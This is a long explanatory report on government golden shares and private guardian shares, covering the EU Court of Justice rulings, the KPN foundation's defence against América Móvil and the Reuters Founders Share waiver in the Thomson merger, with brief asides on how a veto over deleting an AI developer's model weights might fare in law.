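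When the British government approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in 2016, it said it would take a special share in every later nuclear project, so that nobody could sell a significant stake without its consent. The state is also the largest investor in the next station, Sizewell C, so it has much less need of a special share to influence decisions there.

The government acquired a golden share in Royal Mail in 2025, twelve years after privatization, when the Czech businessman Daniel Křetínský's EP Group bought Royal Mail's parent company. The business minister Justin Madders (2024) had announced that, except in very limited circumstances, Royal Mail could not move its headquarters abroad or change its tax residency without the government's permission. The share would last "in perpetuity", including under any later owner. City AM's *‘Czech Sphinx’ Royal Mail takeover signed off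 by government and unions* reported that it also covered changes of ownership, but Madders did not mention such a power.

The share does not cover most of what customers care about. EP Group promised separately to keep delivering first-class letters six days a week at one price across the UK, but only for as long as it controls the business. It also accepted limits on taking money out of Royal Mail until the company could afford it and had met performance targets. EP Group's *Deed of Undertaking* (2024) makes its commitments to the government legally binding. Only the two promises about headquarters and tax, which are also the easiest to check, bind every future owner.

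The argument over who should own Royal Mail has continued despite the golden share. In October 2026 the former Labour minister Darren Jones called in Parliament for the government to renationalise the company (Mahmood, 2026, *Labour’s Darren Jones makes impassioned case for government to renationalise Royal Mail*).

In July 2026 the creditors trying to take control of Thames Water said they were willing to give the government a golden share (Conchie 2026, *Thames Water creditors offer government 'golden share' to fend off nationalisation*). The government had given up its earlier golden share in Thames, along with those in other water companies, in January 1995.

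## The European Court of Justice rulings against state golden shares

British ministers gave up most of their golden shares by choice, but from 2000 the European Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, ruled that governments had no right to many of those that remained. The European Commission, the EU's executive, brought most of these cases. It had warned in 1997 that golden shares could break EU law, and over the next sixteen years it won nearly every case it brought.

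The rulings are based on the free movement of capital. The EU treaty prohibits all restrictions on moving capital between member states, or between them and the rest of the world, but doesn't define a movement of capital. The Court therefore relied on a list in a 1988 directive, which includes "direct investment", meaning a stake that lets its owner take an effective part in managing or controlling a company. Most golden shares exist to stop unwelcome buyers from gaining that kind of influence.

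### The Court's test

Adolff (2002), in *Turn of the Tide*, and the Court's own summary of two of its judgments, European Court of Justice's *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (2003), describe a test that comes down to four questions:

1. Does the measure restrict the movement of capital? It does if it is likely to deter investors from other member states, even if it treats them exactly like domestic ones.
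2. Does it serve a strong enough public interest? Public security counts, and so do other "overriding requirements of the general interest". A government's general financial interests do not.
3. Is it proportionate? It must be suited to its purpose and go no further than necessary.
4. Can investors predict how the government will use it, and challenge the result? The criteria must be objective and known in advance, and anyone affected must be able to go to court.

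A measure that doesn't restrict the movement of capital is lawful without further examination. If the Court finds a restriction, the government has to justify it.

Three judgments on the same day in June 2002 show how the test works. The Court ruled against Portugal and France but in favour of Belgium. Portugal had openly discriminated by barring nationals of other member states from buying more than a set number of shares in certain companies. France had a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, and the Court accepted that maintaining petroleum supplies in a crisis was a legitimate aim. It still ruled against the share because the French rules were imprecise and left ministers too much discretion, according to European Sources Online's *European Court of Justice rules on ‘golden shares’* (2002).

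### BAA and the defence of ordinary company law

BAA took over seven British airports from a state body, the British Airports Authority, when the government privatised it in 1987. The transport secretary held a £1 special share with no vote. European Court of Justice's *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Vereinigtes Königreich Grossbritannien und Nordirland* (2003), the judgment on BAA, reproduces the relevant articles. They capped any one person's holding at 15% of the votes, and the company needed the minister's written consent to:

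- change the cap or the terms of the special share
- give up majority voting control of a subsidiary that owned one of the designated airports
- wind up the company or such a subsidiary
- dispose of a designated airport so that no company in the group ran it any longer.

The drafting was thorough. The articles deemed each of these acts to vary the special share's rights, and "dispose" included mortgaging an airport or giving up possession of it. Directors also had to use their powers over subsidiaries to prevent the subsidiaries from doing what the parent company could not, so the company could not avoid the restrictions by selling through a subsidiary.

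The Commission first wrote to Britain about the share in February 1999 and got no reply. It issued a formal opinion that August, Britain answered in November, and the Commission went to court in 2001.

Britain argued that the special share was an ordinary class of share under company law. It said the cap applied to a British buyer just as it did to a Spanish one, and that nobody needed a permit to buy BAA's shares, since the restrictions were features of the shares. It added that the veto over selling the airports kept no buyer out, because the airports were not for sale. Britain also warned that if the Commission won, ordinary shareholders could use the treaty to renegotiate the rights attached to shares they had already bought.

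The Court rejected this argument on 13 May 2003. It held that the cap and the vetoes, even if they treated all investors equally, affected the position of anyone buying a stake and could therefore deter investors from other member states. Britain had relied on *Keck*, a 1993 ruling that lets countries regulate how shops sell goods, provided the rules burden domestic and imported goods equally. The Court rejected the comparison because BAA's rules affected access to the market itself.

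The court also denied that the restrictions came from the normal operation of company law. BAA's articles had needed and received a minister's approval under the Airports Act 1986, so the state had acted as a public authority. A private founder who wrote the same articles would not be exercising public authority, so this reasoning does not apply to most privately held guardian shares. It also rebuts Britain's warning about other classes of share, at least where no government is involved.

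Britain expressly declined to argue that the public interest justified the share, so the Court never considered the question. Britain gambled instead on arguing that golden shares were not restrictions at all. Winning on that point would have protected every British golden share, whereas a defence based on the needs of airports would have protected only BAA's. The BAA judgment is therefore weak authority on what a government could justify. A narrow veto over closing a major airport might have had a chance. The 15% cap would have been much harder to defend, because it applied to every buyer, however harmless.

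The government announced in September 2003 that it would redeem the share. That removed its veto, but the cap, a separate article in BAA's constitution, remained. In *Vrij verkeer van kapitaal*, a statement reproduced on a Dutch parliamentary site, the Commission complained that Britain had not said whether or when it would remove the cap, and opened new proceedings. Britain took further measures in July 2004, and the Commission closed the case that October, as European Sources Online recorded. By May 2006 the Spanish company Ferrovial was bidding for BAA with a Quebec pension manager and an investment arm of Singapore's government, and the European Commission (2006) cleared the bid under its merger rules.

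The judgment also raised doubts about Britain's other golden shares. In July 2003 a Treasury minister told Parliament that the government held special shares in 25 companies and that each department was reviewing its own (Hansard 2003). The Treasury had counted 14 four years earlier, while Law Gazette's *Golden shares* put the number at more than 70, so the figures evidently depended on who was counting and how. Davies thought the Commission was unlikely to pursue defence companies such as Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, whose special shares have survived.

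### Why Belgium won

Belgium held golden shares in two gas companies. SNTC owned pipelines, and Distrigaz owned gas transport and storage facilities. The shares dated from 1994, and in 1998 Belgium told the Commission that it had never used the powers they gave it.

The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002) describes two powers of the energy minister. A company had to notify the minister before selling, pledging or changing the use of its main pipelines or other strategic assets, and the minister had 21 days to object. The minister could also appoint two government representatives to each board. They had no vote, but within four working days they could ask the minister to annul a decision that conflicted with national energy policy. Their request suspended the decision, which became final if the minister did not annul it within eight more working days. If the board had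 properly invited the representatives, it would therefore know within twelve working days whether its decision was final.

Belgium said the powers protected energy supplies in a crisis. The Court agreed that this was a legitimate aim, but said a government may rely on public security only where there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society". It then examined whether the powers went further than was necessary to protect energy supplies.

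Spain failed the same test a year later, on the day of the BAA judgment. A 1995 law had required five privatised companies to get government approval for their largest decisions. The Court saw no strategic interest to protect in two of them, a tobacco company and a commercial bank, because they did not exist to provide public services. It accepted that security of supply could matter for the oil company Repsol, the electricity company Endesa and the telephone company Telefónica, but found the Spanish powers much too broad.

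| | Belgium's gas companies: upheld | Repsol, Endesa and Telefónica: struck down |
|---|---|---|
| How the power worked | The company decided, and the minister could object | The company needed approval first |
| Decisions covered | Disposal or changed use of strategic assets, and related management decisions | Fundamental decisions such as mergers, demergers and winding-up |
| Grounds for using it | A threat to energy policy objectives | No conditions on the government's discretion |
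| Court review | The minister had to give reasons, which a court could review | Courts could hear a case but had no precise criteria to apply |

The Court held that the Spanish system's ten-year limit did not make it lawful. Britain had defended its electricity shares by saying that they gave new companies a few years to establish themselves, but that argument would not have been enough under this ruling either.

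The Court was fairly generous to Belgium. "The national interest in the energy sector" is not a very exact criterion, and the judges accepted the government's statement, which the Commission had not contradicted, that the minister had to give reasons. They also faulted the Commission for not showing that a less restrictive measure would work. The Commission had suggested long-term supply contracts and licences, but the Court doubted that these would allow a quick enough response in an emergency.

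The Belgian powers also had a different target from most British ones. They let the state object to what an owner did with the pipelines, but did not stop anyone from buying the gas companies. A veto over deleting an AI developer's stored model weights would work similarly, because it would protect an identifiable asset regardless of who owned the company.

### Volkswagen

Germany turned Volkswagen into a share company by a special law in 1960. At that time the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony, where the carmaker has its headquarters, each owned 20%. The law did not create a golden share in the strict sense. It contained three rules that gave the two governments more influence than their stakes would normally bring:

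- Each could appoint two members of the supervisory board, which oversees the company's managers, as long as it owned any shares at all. Under general company law the two together could have appointed at most three.
- No shareholder could cast more votes than a 20% stake would carry.
- Important resolutions needed 80% support instead of the usual 75%, so a holder of just over 20% could block them, as in practice could Lower Saxony with its stake of about 20%.

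An investor who bought 60% of Volkswagen would therefore have had no more votes than Lower Saxony with 20%. Without the voting cap, the investor would have 60% of the votes, enough to win ordinary resolutions, but Lower Saxony could still block changes to the company's constitution.

The Commission won its case in October 2007. According to the European Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (2007), the judges treated the rules as the state's own because only the legislature could change them. They accepted that the voting cap or the 80% rule alone might help or hurt any shareholder, but found that together the rules gave the governments considerable influence for a smaller investment than general company law would require. Germany said it was protecting workers, minority shareholders and jobs, but could not explain why any of these required governments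 to have special powers at Volkswagen.

Germany then repealed the appointment right and the voting cap but kept the 80% rule. The Commission thought the 80% rule was unlawful even on its own and went back to court. It asked for a penalty of €282,725.10 a day until Germany complied, and a lump sum that would have come to about €68 million by the date of the second judgment.

In October 2013 the Court dismissed the Commission's claim. As the Court explains in *La Cour de justice rejette le recours formé par la Commission* (2013), it had condemned the 80% rule only in combination with the voting cap, which Germany had since repealed. The Court's adviser had criticised the judges for leaving "room for argument" in their 2007 ruling, Courthouse News reported. Lower Saxony, with a stake of about 20%, kept its power to block important decisions.

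The Commission also complained that Volkswagen's own articles contained a similar blocking rule. The Court refused to consider this, because the 2007 case had concerned only the law. It therefore did not decide whether a government may keep the benefit of a rule that a company has copied from a statute into its articles.

### The record and its critics

Governments almost always lost golden share cases before the Court between 2000 and 2013. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a 2026 briefing by the European Corporate Governance Institute, counts 18 rulings in that period and two arrangements that survived. The Netherlands, for example, lost over its shares in the telephone company KPN and the postal company TPG. Antonaki's *Privatisations and golden shares* (2019) counts only one success, Belgium's. The counts may differ because the Belgian judgment covered two companies. The briefing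 is also unreliable on some details. It misdates the BAA ruling to 2002 and says the Court found Volkswagen's blocking minority disproportionate, which the 2013 judgment contradicts.

Several scholars think the Court reached this result by defining a restriction too widely. Adolff sets out the basic objection that golden shares hardly affect most investors. A pension fund that wants 1% of an airport company can buy it whether or not there is a 15% cap. The cap affects only someone who wants control, so it restricts the market for control of companies more than the market for capital. Adolff also gives the reply, which Oxera later made about Britain's capped companies, that the pension fund loses a takeover premium when bidders are kept away.

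Antonaki goes further, arguing that the Court has in effect adopted one model of capitalism, in which control should match the amount invested, and imposed it on countries that organise their companies differently. Many private companies do not follow that model. In a 2007 study of 464 European companies, 44% had at least one arrangement, such as multiple-vote shares, voting caps or priority shares, that separated control from investment. Antonaki would borrow the narrower approach of *Keck*, which Britain had urged in the BAA case, and leave states more room to take part in markets.

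Szabados, in *Recent Golden Share Cases in the Jurisprudence of the Court of Justice*, argues that the Court has also been unclear about which treaty freedom applies. Besides the free movement of capital, the treaty protects freedom of establishment, the right to set up or run a business in another member state. In a 2009 case about Italy, the Court examined vetoes over mergers and other strategic decisions under freedom of establishment. It examined a power to oppose purchases of stakes of 5% or more under both freedoms, because 5% can bring real influence in a company with many small shareholders. Szabados finds the line between the two freedoms hard to draw. The distinction matters because the free movement of capital also protects investors from outside the EU, such as an American bidder, while freedom of establishment generally does not.

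The Court's wide definition of a restriction did more harm because governments could rarely justify their restrictions, partly since they had written their powers to leave ministers as free as possible. The Court rejected the Spanish and French shares as too broad and vague, even where it accepted their purpose. The critics have a better case over BAA and Volkswagen, where a cap or a voting threshold was predictable and applied to everyone. But Britain offered no justification, and Germany's was weak.

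### What governments used instead

In a study summarised by ECGI, the political scientist Benjamin Werner (2017) found that most states abolished their golden shares after the rulings, but that their willingness depended on having "protective equivalents", meaning existing laws or institutions that protected the same interests. France could give up its share in Elf-Aquitaine because it already had rules for screening foreign investment in energy. Germany and Italy had no comparable substitute and resisted for years. Portugal and Greece eventually gave theirs up as a condition of international rescue loans.

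The briefing also mentions Britain's water and electricity companies, where regulators already had effective powers. These cases are weaker evidence about compliance, because most of the golden shares were gone by 1995, before the Court's first ruling on such shares. They support the broader point that a government gives up a veto more easily when a regulator can do the same job.

Investment screening has since become the main substitute for golden shares across the EU. A screening law lets a government examine a foreign purchase in a sensitive industry and block it or attach conditions. It covers a whole sector instead of a single company, so the government does not need to hold shares in any company. A 2019 EU regulation set up a system for exchanging information but let each country decide whether to screen. Governments notified 477 investments through the system in 2024, and 26 of the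 27 member states had screening laws by December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*.

A revised regulation makes screening compulsory. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 January 2028. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) describes the main changes:

- Every country must screen investments in a minimum list of fields, including military equipment, semiconductors, critical raw materials and some general-purpose AI models.
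- Screening now extends to buyers based in the EU but controlled from outside it. The Court had confirmed in a 2023 case involving a company called Xella that the old regulation did not cover them.
- The first phase of a review may last at most 45 days, but the second has no deadline.
- Investors have a right to be heard before a decision and to challenge it in court.
- National governments still make the decisions. The Commission can only give a non-binding opinion.

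The right to go to court and the deadline for the first phase resemble the features that saved Belgium's shares, but the second phase has no deadline, so a buyer has much less certainty than under Belgium's 21-day limit. Screening also protects fewer interests than a golden share can. It applies only to foreign investors and tests only for security and public order, so it would not stop existing owners from closing an airport or a domestic buyer from dropping a promise. A government could use the new rules to examine a foreign bid for an AI developer, but a plan to delete the developer's old models would not by itself be a reason to refuse the bid.

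Britain left the EU in 2020, so the Commission can no longer take it to court over a new golden share. Britain has its own screening law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which covers British as well as foreign buyers and includes AI among its sensitive sectors. Ministers nevertheless took the Royal Mail golden share in 2025. If Britain were still a member state, it would have had to justify that permanent veto, and wanting to keep the company's tax revenue would not have been enough.

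## KPN: a state share struck down and a private foundation that blocked a bid

The Dutch telephone company KPN once had two guardians, both dating from its privatization in 1994. The state held a special share, and a private foundation held an option to buy almost half the votes. The European Court of Justice ruled against the state's share in 2006. The foundation kept its option and used it in 2013 against a takeover bid from the Mexican company América Móvil.

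### The state's shares in KPN and TPG

The Netherlands turned its post and telephone service into a company in 1989. It sold 30% of the shares in 1994 and another 20% in 1995, and kept a special share. When the company split into KPN (telephones) and TPG (post) in 1998, the state took a special share in each.

Neither share came with an ownership cap, so anyone could buy as much of KPN as they liked. But KPN needed the state's approval for a long list of decisions, which the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2006) sets out. These included issuing shares, merging, splitting, dissolving itself, paying dividends in shares, changing the articles in ways that affected the state's rights, and making an investment that would push its own capital below 30% of its total resources.

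The government had promised to use the KPN share only if its interests as a major shareholder required it, and the TPG share only for that reason or to protect the universal postal service. It had also promised not to use either share to shield the companies from hostile bids.

The Commission sued anyway, in 2004. The government mainly argued that the special shares were not "State measures", so the Treaty's rules on capital did not apply to them. This argument had some merit, because the Dutch Civil Code lets any company attach special rights of control to some of its shares, and no special law had created these. The government added that the shares affected only the management of the two companies, and that any effect on investors was too uncertain to count.

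The Court rejected all of this on 28 September 2006. It held that the special shares were State measures because their introduction into the articles was "the result of decisions taken by the Netherlands State" during privatization, in order to reserve special rights. The test is therefore who decided to create the right and why, even if the right is in a private document and company law would have let a private founder write the same thing. The Court had reached the same result in the BAA case, where a minister had approved the articles under an Act of Parliament, but it had no such Act to rely on here.

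It also explained how a veto could deter investors who did not want to control KPN. If the state vetoed a decision that management thought profitable, the share price might fall, and small investors would lose money along with large ones. The promise not to block hostile bids did not remove that risk.

The government offered no public interest to justify the KPN share. For years it had told the Dutch parliament that telecoms regulation already protected the public and that the share mainly protected the state's own investment. The Court does not accept protecting a state's investment as a justification. The government defended the TPG share as a way to protect the universal postal service. The Court accepted that aim, but the state's powers reached well beyond the postal service. The state could also use them without following precise criteria or giving reasons, so a court could not review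 their use.

The state sold the KPN share back to the company in December 2005, before the judgment, but the Court assesses the situation as it stood at the Commission's deadline, in this case April 2003. The state also gave up the TPG share. The articles priced that share at 48 cents, which TPG never paid because carrying out a sale would have cost more.

### An option on almost half the votes

A Dutch foundation, or *stichting*, has no members or shareholders, so a bidder cannot buy it. Many listed Dutch companies have set one up as a takeover defence. The company gives the foundation an option to buy new preference shares, but the foundation normally holds no shares or votes. If the foundation's board decides that the company is under threat, the foundation exercises the option and becomes the largest voter. These are step-in votes, but they are triggered by the board's judgment rather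 than a fixed event.

KPN's foundation exists to represent the interests of the company and everyone involved in it, in part by keeping out influences that might threaten KPN's "continuity, independence or identity", according to Foundation Preference Shares B KPN. The terms of its option are in Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Option Agreement Preference Shares B*, signed on 3 June 1994:

- The foundation may take up new shares equal to the company's whole issued capital, less one share.
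- It pays the nominal value rather than the market price, and only a quarter of that at first.
- It votes the shares "completely independently", in line with its objects.
- It cannot transfer the option to anyone else.
- Before the option is exercised, either side may end the agreement on three months' notice.

Under the notice clause, a hostile owner who had taken over KPN's board could cancel the defence, but the foundation would have three months to use it first.

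KPN originally had a matching right to place preference shares with the foundation. Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Agreements with KPN* explains that KPN lost the use of that right in April 2006, when shareholders declined to renew the directors' authority to issue such shares. This probably made the foundation a better guardian, because KPN's directors can no longer trigger the defence to save their own jobs without the foundation's agreement.

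Suppose a company has 100 votes and a bidder holds 30. The foundation takes up 99 new shares:

| | Votes before | Share before | Votes after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder | 30 | 30% | 30 | 15.1% |
| Other shareholders | 70 | 70% | 70 | 35.2% |
| Foundation | 0 | 0% | 99 | 49.7% |

The bidder's share of the votes has halved, though it has sold no shares. The foundation is just short of a majority, but it will usually win in practice. If only two of the other shareholders' 70 votes go uncast, the foundation has 99 votes against at most 98. To outvote the foundation, a bidder would have to buy all 70.

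Greenhalgh lost control of his cinema company when other shareholders created new votes to suit themselves. KPN's defence also dilutes existing votes by creating new ones, but the company disclosed it in the 1994 prospectus, so anyone who bought shares could know about it.

### August 2013

América Móvil, controlled by the Mexican businessman Carlos Slim, already owned just under 30% of KPN (1,267,677,000 shares) when it announced on 9 August 2013 that it would offer €2.40 a share for the rest. Converge Digest's *América Móvil bids for KPN* put the premium at about 35% over the average price of the previous 30 trading days.

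The foundation published a note of concern four days later. On 29 August it exercised its option in full and received 4,258,098,272 preference shares. América Móvil's share of the votes fell from just under 30% to just under 15%.

The foundation could buy votes on this scale cheaply. KPN's shares had a nominal value of 24 cents each at the end of 2006. If that had not changed, a quarter of the total nominal value came to about €255 million, which the foundation could borrow. América Móvil's offer valued the company at €10.2 billion, according to SBS's *America Movil drops offer for Dutch KPN*.

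The foundation, Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN (2013), objected mainly to how América Móvil had made its bid. The company had not tried to agree a merger protocol with KPN, and had sent its offer document to the Dutch market regulator without consulting KPN. The foundation said that Dutch custom is for the two sides to negotiate first and settle matters such as jobs, strategy and infrastructure, including how long each promise lasts and how it will be enforced. It wanted América Móvil to start such talks with KPN's board and the Dutch government. It described its holding as temporary and said it supported KPN's plan to sell its German subsidiary, E-Plus.

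Talks followed, and América Móvil withdrew on 16 October. *América Móvil drops KPN takeover bid* (2013) gives both sides' accounts. América Móvil blamed the foundation and complained that KPN's shareholders had not been free to decide. It said that it had made proposals on employment, national security and minority shareholders, and that KPN would not discuss them further unless the price went up. KPN replied that the price had never changed, and that it could not get acceptable commitments on "content, firmness, duration and enforceability".

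In both accounts, price was a large part of the dispute, although the foundation had hardly mentioned it in August. But without the foundation, América Móvil would not have needed to negotiate. It could have put its offer of €2.40 a share to the shareholders and quite possibly won control. Instead, the talks failed and América Móvil withdrew, so there was no jobs guarantee like the one the British government obtained from BP over Britoil.

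KPN's other shareholders may have lost money when the foundation blocked the bid. The share price fell after the bid was withdrawn. Associated Press' *KPN shares sell off after takeover falls apart* (2013) quoted an analyst, Jos Versteeg, who thought shareholders would have been better off with the offer and now owned shares worth no more than about €2. KPN's chief executive answered that the sale of E-Plus had left the company with plenty of money.

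KPN's shareholders did not turn against the defence. On 10 November the foundation asked KPN to cancel its preference shares, and a shareholders' meeting agreed on 10 January 2014. KPN (2014) reported that the same meeting approved a cut in the nominal value of KPN's shares to make the preference shares cheaper. A majority of the ordinary shares present voted for the cut, so it did not pass on the foundation's votes alone. The nominal value is now 4 cents, and the foundation would have to make a first payment of about €43 million to exercise its option in full.

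In March, after a two-month period for objections, KPN cancelled the shares and repaid the foundation, with an extra amount in place of a dividend (KPN 2014). The 1994 agreement counts shares taken up earlier against the maximum, so on a literal reading the foundation might have been able to use this defence only once. Evidently the agreement was not applied that way, because the regulator's register, in AFM's *Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN* (2014), shows the foundation holding an option over 4,270,254,663 shares on the day of the cancellation.

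The foundation chose to give up its votes early. Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Policy of the Foundation* says that, barring exceptional circumstances, it should vote for only a limited period, because KPN's managers should not ignore a change in the balance of power among shareholders for long. This policy makes sense for a defence meant to buy time, but not for the guardian of a permanent promise.

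### Whether the Treaty binds private guardians

The foundation's purpose, protecting KPN's identity and independence, is at least as vague as anything the Court condemned in the state's shares. An investor who fears that a veto will lower the share price has the same reason to fear it whether the state or a foundation holds the veto. Neither vagueness nor the effect on investors therefore explains why the state's role as guardian was unlawful and the foundation's was not.

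The usual answer is that the Treaty freedoms bind states, because a government has public aims and can write the law, whereas private founders only make an offer that investors are free to refuse. But the Treaty prohibits "all restrictions" on the movement of capital without specifying who must impose them, and the Court has applied other freedoms to private bodies. *Company Law and Free Movement of Capital* (Ringe, 2010) collects the cases. The Court applied the free movement of workers to football's transfer rules in *Bosman* (1995) and to a private bank's hiring conditions in *Angonese* (2000). It applied freedom of establishment to a trade union's action against a ferry company in *Viking* (2007). None of these cases concerned capital or a company's articles.

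Football associations and unions can shut someone out of a whole trade, which a single company's articles cannot do. That is a fair reason for treating them differently, but it does not explain *Angonese*, where the private party was one employer. Private restrictions might also be challenged indirectly, through the state. In 1997 the Court held France responsible for failing to stop private individuals from obstructing imports of farm produce. By analogy, a state might be at fault for company laws that let private shareholders keep out foreign investors. If courts accepted this argument, much of European company law would be open to challenge, including the multiple-vote shares and voting caps that many companies use.

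A German dispute came close to raising the question. The articles of the steelmaker ThyssenKrupp gave a private foundation, its largest shareholder, the right to appoint members of the supervisory board. Other shareholders sued, and their case was already in the German courts when the European Court ruled against a similar right held by two governments at Volkswagen in October 2007. The shareholders lost in Germany's highest civil court in 2009 and, as Ringe notes, had no success in the Constitutional Court. German law lets any company's articles create such rights for up to a third of the seats. These national decisions don't settle the question for the EU.

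Antonaki, in *Keck in Capital?*, would draw the line elsewhere, between a state acting as a public authority and a state acting as a shareholder. Only special rights that depart from ordinary company law would then count as restrictions. Britain should have won the BAA case by this standard, because the articles were still a private agreement even with a minister's approval. The Netherlands would have had a good argument too. But a government selling a company it owns outright can write almost anything into the articles beforehand, so if ordinary company law allows golden shares, Antonaki's test would allow most of them again. The Court's test is stricter on states but harder for them to get around.

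EU legislation also suggests that the Treaty does not prohibit private defences. The Takeover Directive of 2004 contains a "breakthrough" rule, which disables certain defences during a bid and again once the bidder holds 75% of the voting capital. It covers limits on voting, shares with multiple votes and special rights to appoint directors. But the directive lets each member state decide whether to impose the rule, and the Netherlands chose not to. Making the rule optional would have made little sense if the Treaty already prohibited private defences. This is good evidence that the legislators assumed it did not, but a directive cannot change what the Treaty means. The Commission later considered a general rule that votes should match investment, but dropped the idea after its 2007 study.

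### Where a state stands behind private articles

The Portuguese state held 500 golden shares in the telephone company Portugal Telecom, created by the company's articles. The privatization law allowed the articles to create these shares but did not create them itself, and they were meant to remain state property, according to RTTNews' *EU Court Rules Portuguese Government's Golden Share In Portugal Telecom Illegal*. The shares gave the state a veto over decisions including changes to the articles.

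In the summer of 2010, Spain's Telefónica wanted to buy Portugal Telecom's stake in the Brazilian mobile operator Vivo. The other shareholders approved the sale, but the Portuguese state used its 500 golden shares to block it, according to Telecompaper's *EU court rules govt's golden shares in PT illegal*. On 8 July the European Court of Justice ruled the golden shares unlawful. The following year it ruled against a similar arrangement at the Portuguese energy company GALP. According to that judgment, the privatization law let a company's articles require a state-appointed director to approve certain resolutions.

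In an Italian case from 2007, the special rights came from the general Civil Code rather than a privatization law. The code allowed a company's articles to give public bodies special rights to appoint directors. The city of Milan used this to choose most of the board of an energy company in which it held a third of the shares. The Court ruled against the arrangement because the code gave public shareholders rights that private ones could not have.

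KPN's own foundation is an awkward case under these rulings. The Dutch state approved the foundation's option in March 1994, as future holder of the special share, and the agreement requires the foundation to send the state a copy of any exercise notice. América Móvil could have argued that the option was also the result of state decisions taken during privatization. The best reply is that the state reserved nothing for itself, since the foundation decided when to exercise the option and cast the votes itself. It seems no court ever considered the point. The Dutch postal company PostNL, which grew out of TPG, has a protective foundation with much the same option.

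### A private trust, and a state that requires one

If the founders of a Dutch AI developer gave a private trust a veto over deleting the developer's model weights, the EU's rules on capital would probably not apply under current law, because the founders would have chosen the veto under a code open to everyone. The breakthrough rule would not obviously apply either, even in a country that had adopted it, since a veto over one asset is neither a limit on voting nor a right to appoint directors. Dutch law would still require the trust and everyone else involved in the company's organisation to act reasonably and fairly towards one another, and a court could refuse to give effect to the veto if using it would be unacceptable by that standard.

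If the Dutch government held the share instead, the veto would be a State measure and the government would have to justify it. The same would very likely be true if a statute obliged developers to issue the share to a private trust, because the right would again result from a state decision. The Court has never considered whether protecting a promise to an AI system is a strong enough public interest to justify such a veto. The Belgian gas ruling suggests that the veto would be more likely to survive if it covered only the stored weights and the guardian had to act within a short deadline and give reasons that a court could review.

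Less direct pressure is harder to classify. A government might offer a developer public money on condition that it create the share, or insist on choosing some of the trustees. The founders would then have agreed to the veto partly because the state wanted it, and the Court of Justice did not specify in its KPN or Portuguese judgments how much state influence is enough. A developer in the EU that wanted a secure guardian share would do better to create it before any government asked.

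## The Reuters Founders Share and the 2008 Thomson merger

The guardian of Reuters, the London news agency, held a single £1 share that could outvote all the others combined, whereas KPN's foundation had to pay for its votes and could hold at most just under half of the company's total. In May 2007 the Reuters guardian agreed not to use its share against the Thomson family of Canada, who took majority control of Reuters the following April.

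### From an agreement among newspapers to a share

The Trust Principles date from 1941, when newspapers owned Reuters. By 1953 four press associations from Britain, Australia and New Zealand held all of its stock, and they agreed to follow a set of principles in using it. Reuters Group's *Form 6-K* (2008), which reproduces the merger documents, traces this history. The agreement bound only its signatories, which was enough while they owned all the stock.

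In 1984 Reuters floated on the London Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, so people could buy shares without signing an agreement to uphold the Principles. To protect the Principles, its owners put them in the company's articles and created the Founders Share. A new company, Reuters Founders Share Company, held the share. It has no shareholders, and its only members are its directors, known as the trustees. A nomination committee selects new trustees and the existing trustees appoint them, according to Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees*.

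Thomson and Reuters' *Recommended Transaction*, the joint announcement of the merger, sets out the five Principles as they stood in 2007:

1. Reuters shall never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction".
2. Its integrity, independence and freedom from bias shall always be fully preserved.
3. It shall supply unbiased and reliable news to the media and its other customers.
4. It shall pay due regard to the many interests it serves besides the media.
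5. It shall spare no effort to expand and adapt its services so as to keep its leading position.

Only the first Principle is easy to check. The fifth is close to an ordinary business objective, and a board could cite it to support almost any merger. The articles also required directors only to have "due regard" to the Principles, as far as their other duties allowed.

The trustees' protection came from three firmer rules:

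- **A 15% ownership cap.** If anyone reached 15%, the directors had to order them to sell down, and they lost their votes until they did.
- **A veto.** The trustees could defeat any resolution to change the articles that protected the Principles.
- **Step-in votes.** If anyone gained control of 30% of the votes, or tried to, the trustees could cast as many votes as it took to pass or defeat any resolution.

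Suppose Reuters had 100 votes, and a bidder bought 30 and won over the holders of the other 70. The trustees could still cast 101 votes against them. The trustees could also pass resolutions, so they could have removed the bidder's directors and elected others. The share normally carried no votes, so these powers did not affect Reuters until a bidder appeared.

The cap seems to have been the main protection for Reuters' independence. In its own history, Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company credits the trustees' "absolute refusal" to relax the 15% limit with defeating attacks on that independence after the flotation. One of its chairmen later mentioned "the Murdoch case" as an example, in an interview for *Principles and power*, published by The Baron, a news site for people who have worked at Reuters. The trustees do not appear ever to have cast the step-in votes, but a bidder who knows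 that 30% will bring no control has little reason to buy it.

### The waiver

Thomson was a Canadian information group. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, controlled about 70% of its shares. In early 2007, Thomson proposed to acquire Reuters, and the talks became public on 8 May.

The two companies would combine but formally remain separate. A new London company, Thomson Reuters PLC, would buy Reuters, and Thomson would become Thomson Reuters Corporation, based in Toronto. Both would have the same directors, and their shareholders would vote together on most matters. Thomson Reuters (2007) valued Reuters at about £8.7 billion. Woodbridge would own about 53% of the combined business, Thomson's other shareholders 23% and Reuters' shareholders 24%.

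Under the existing articles, Woodbridge would have had to reduce its stake from 53% to below 15%, and until it did, the trustees could have outvoted it on everything. The merger needed the trustees' consent, which they gave before the companies signed. Reuters Group's *Form 6-K* (2007) contains the merger agreement of 15 May, which lists the consent among its accompanying documents and obliges Woodbridge to sign any agreement with the trustees that the consent required.

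Several journalists' unions had written to the trustees the day before, asking them to scrutinise the merger closely, as Press Gazette's *Union concern over Thomson-Reuters merger* (2007) reported. The trustees may have been considering the proposal for months, but outsiders had only a week to comment, and the terms were nearly final by then. The acquisition closed on 17 April 2008, according to Thomson Reuters' *Form 40-F and Form 20-F*.

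The trustees exempted Woodbridge from both the 15% and the 30% limits for as long as the family controlled it. The draft agreement that Reuters Group published two months before closing makes this exemption irrevocable. "Family" includes every descendant of the first Lord Thomson of Fleet, their spouses and trusts mainly for their benefit, so the exemption could last for generations.

### What the trustees got in return

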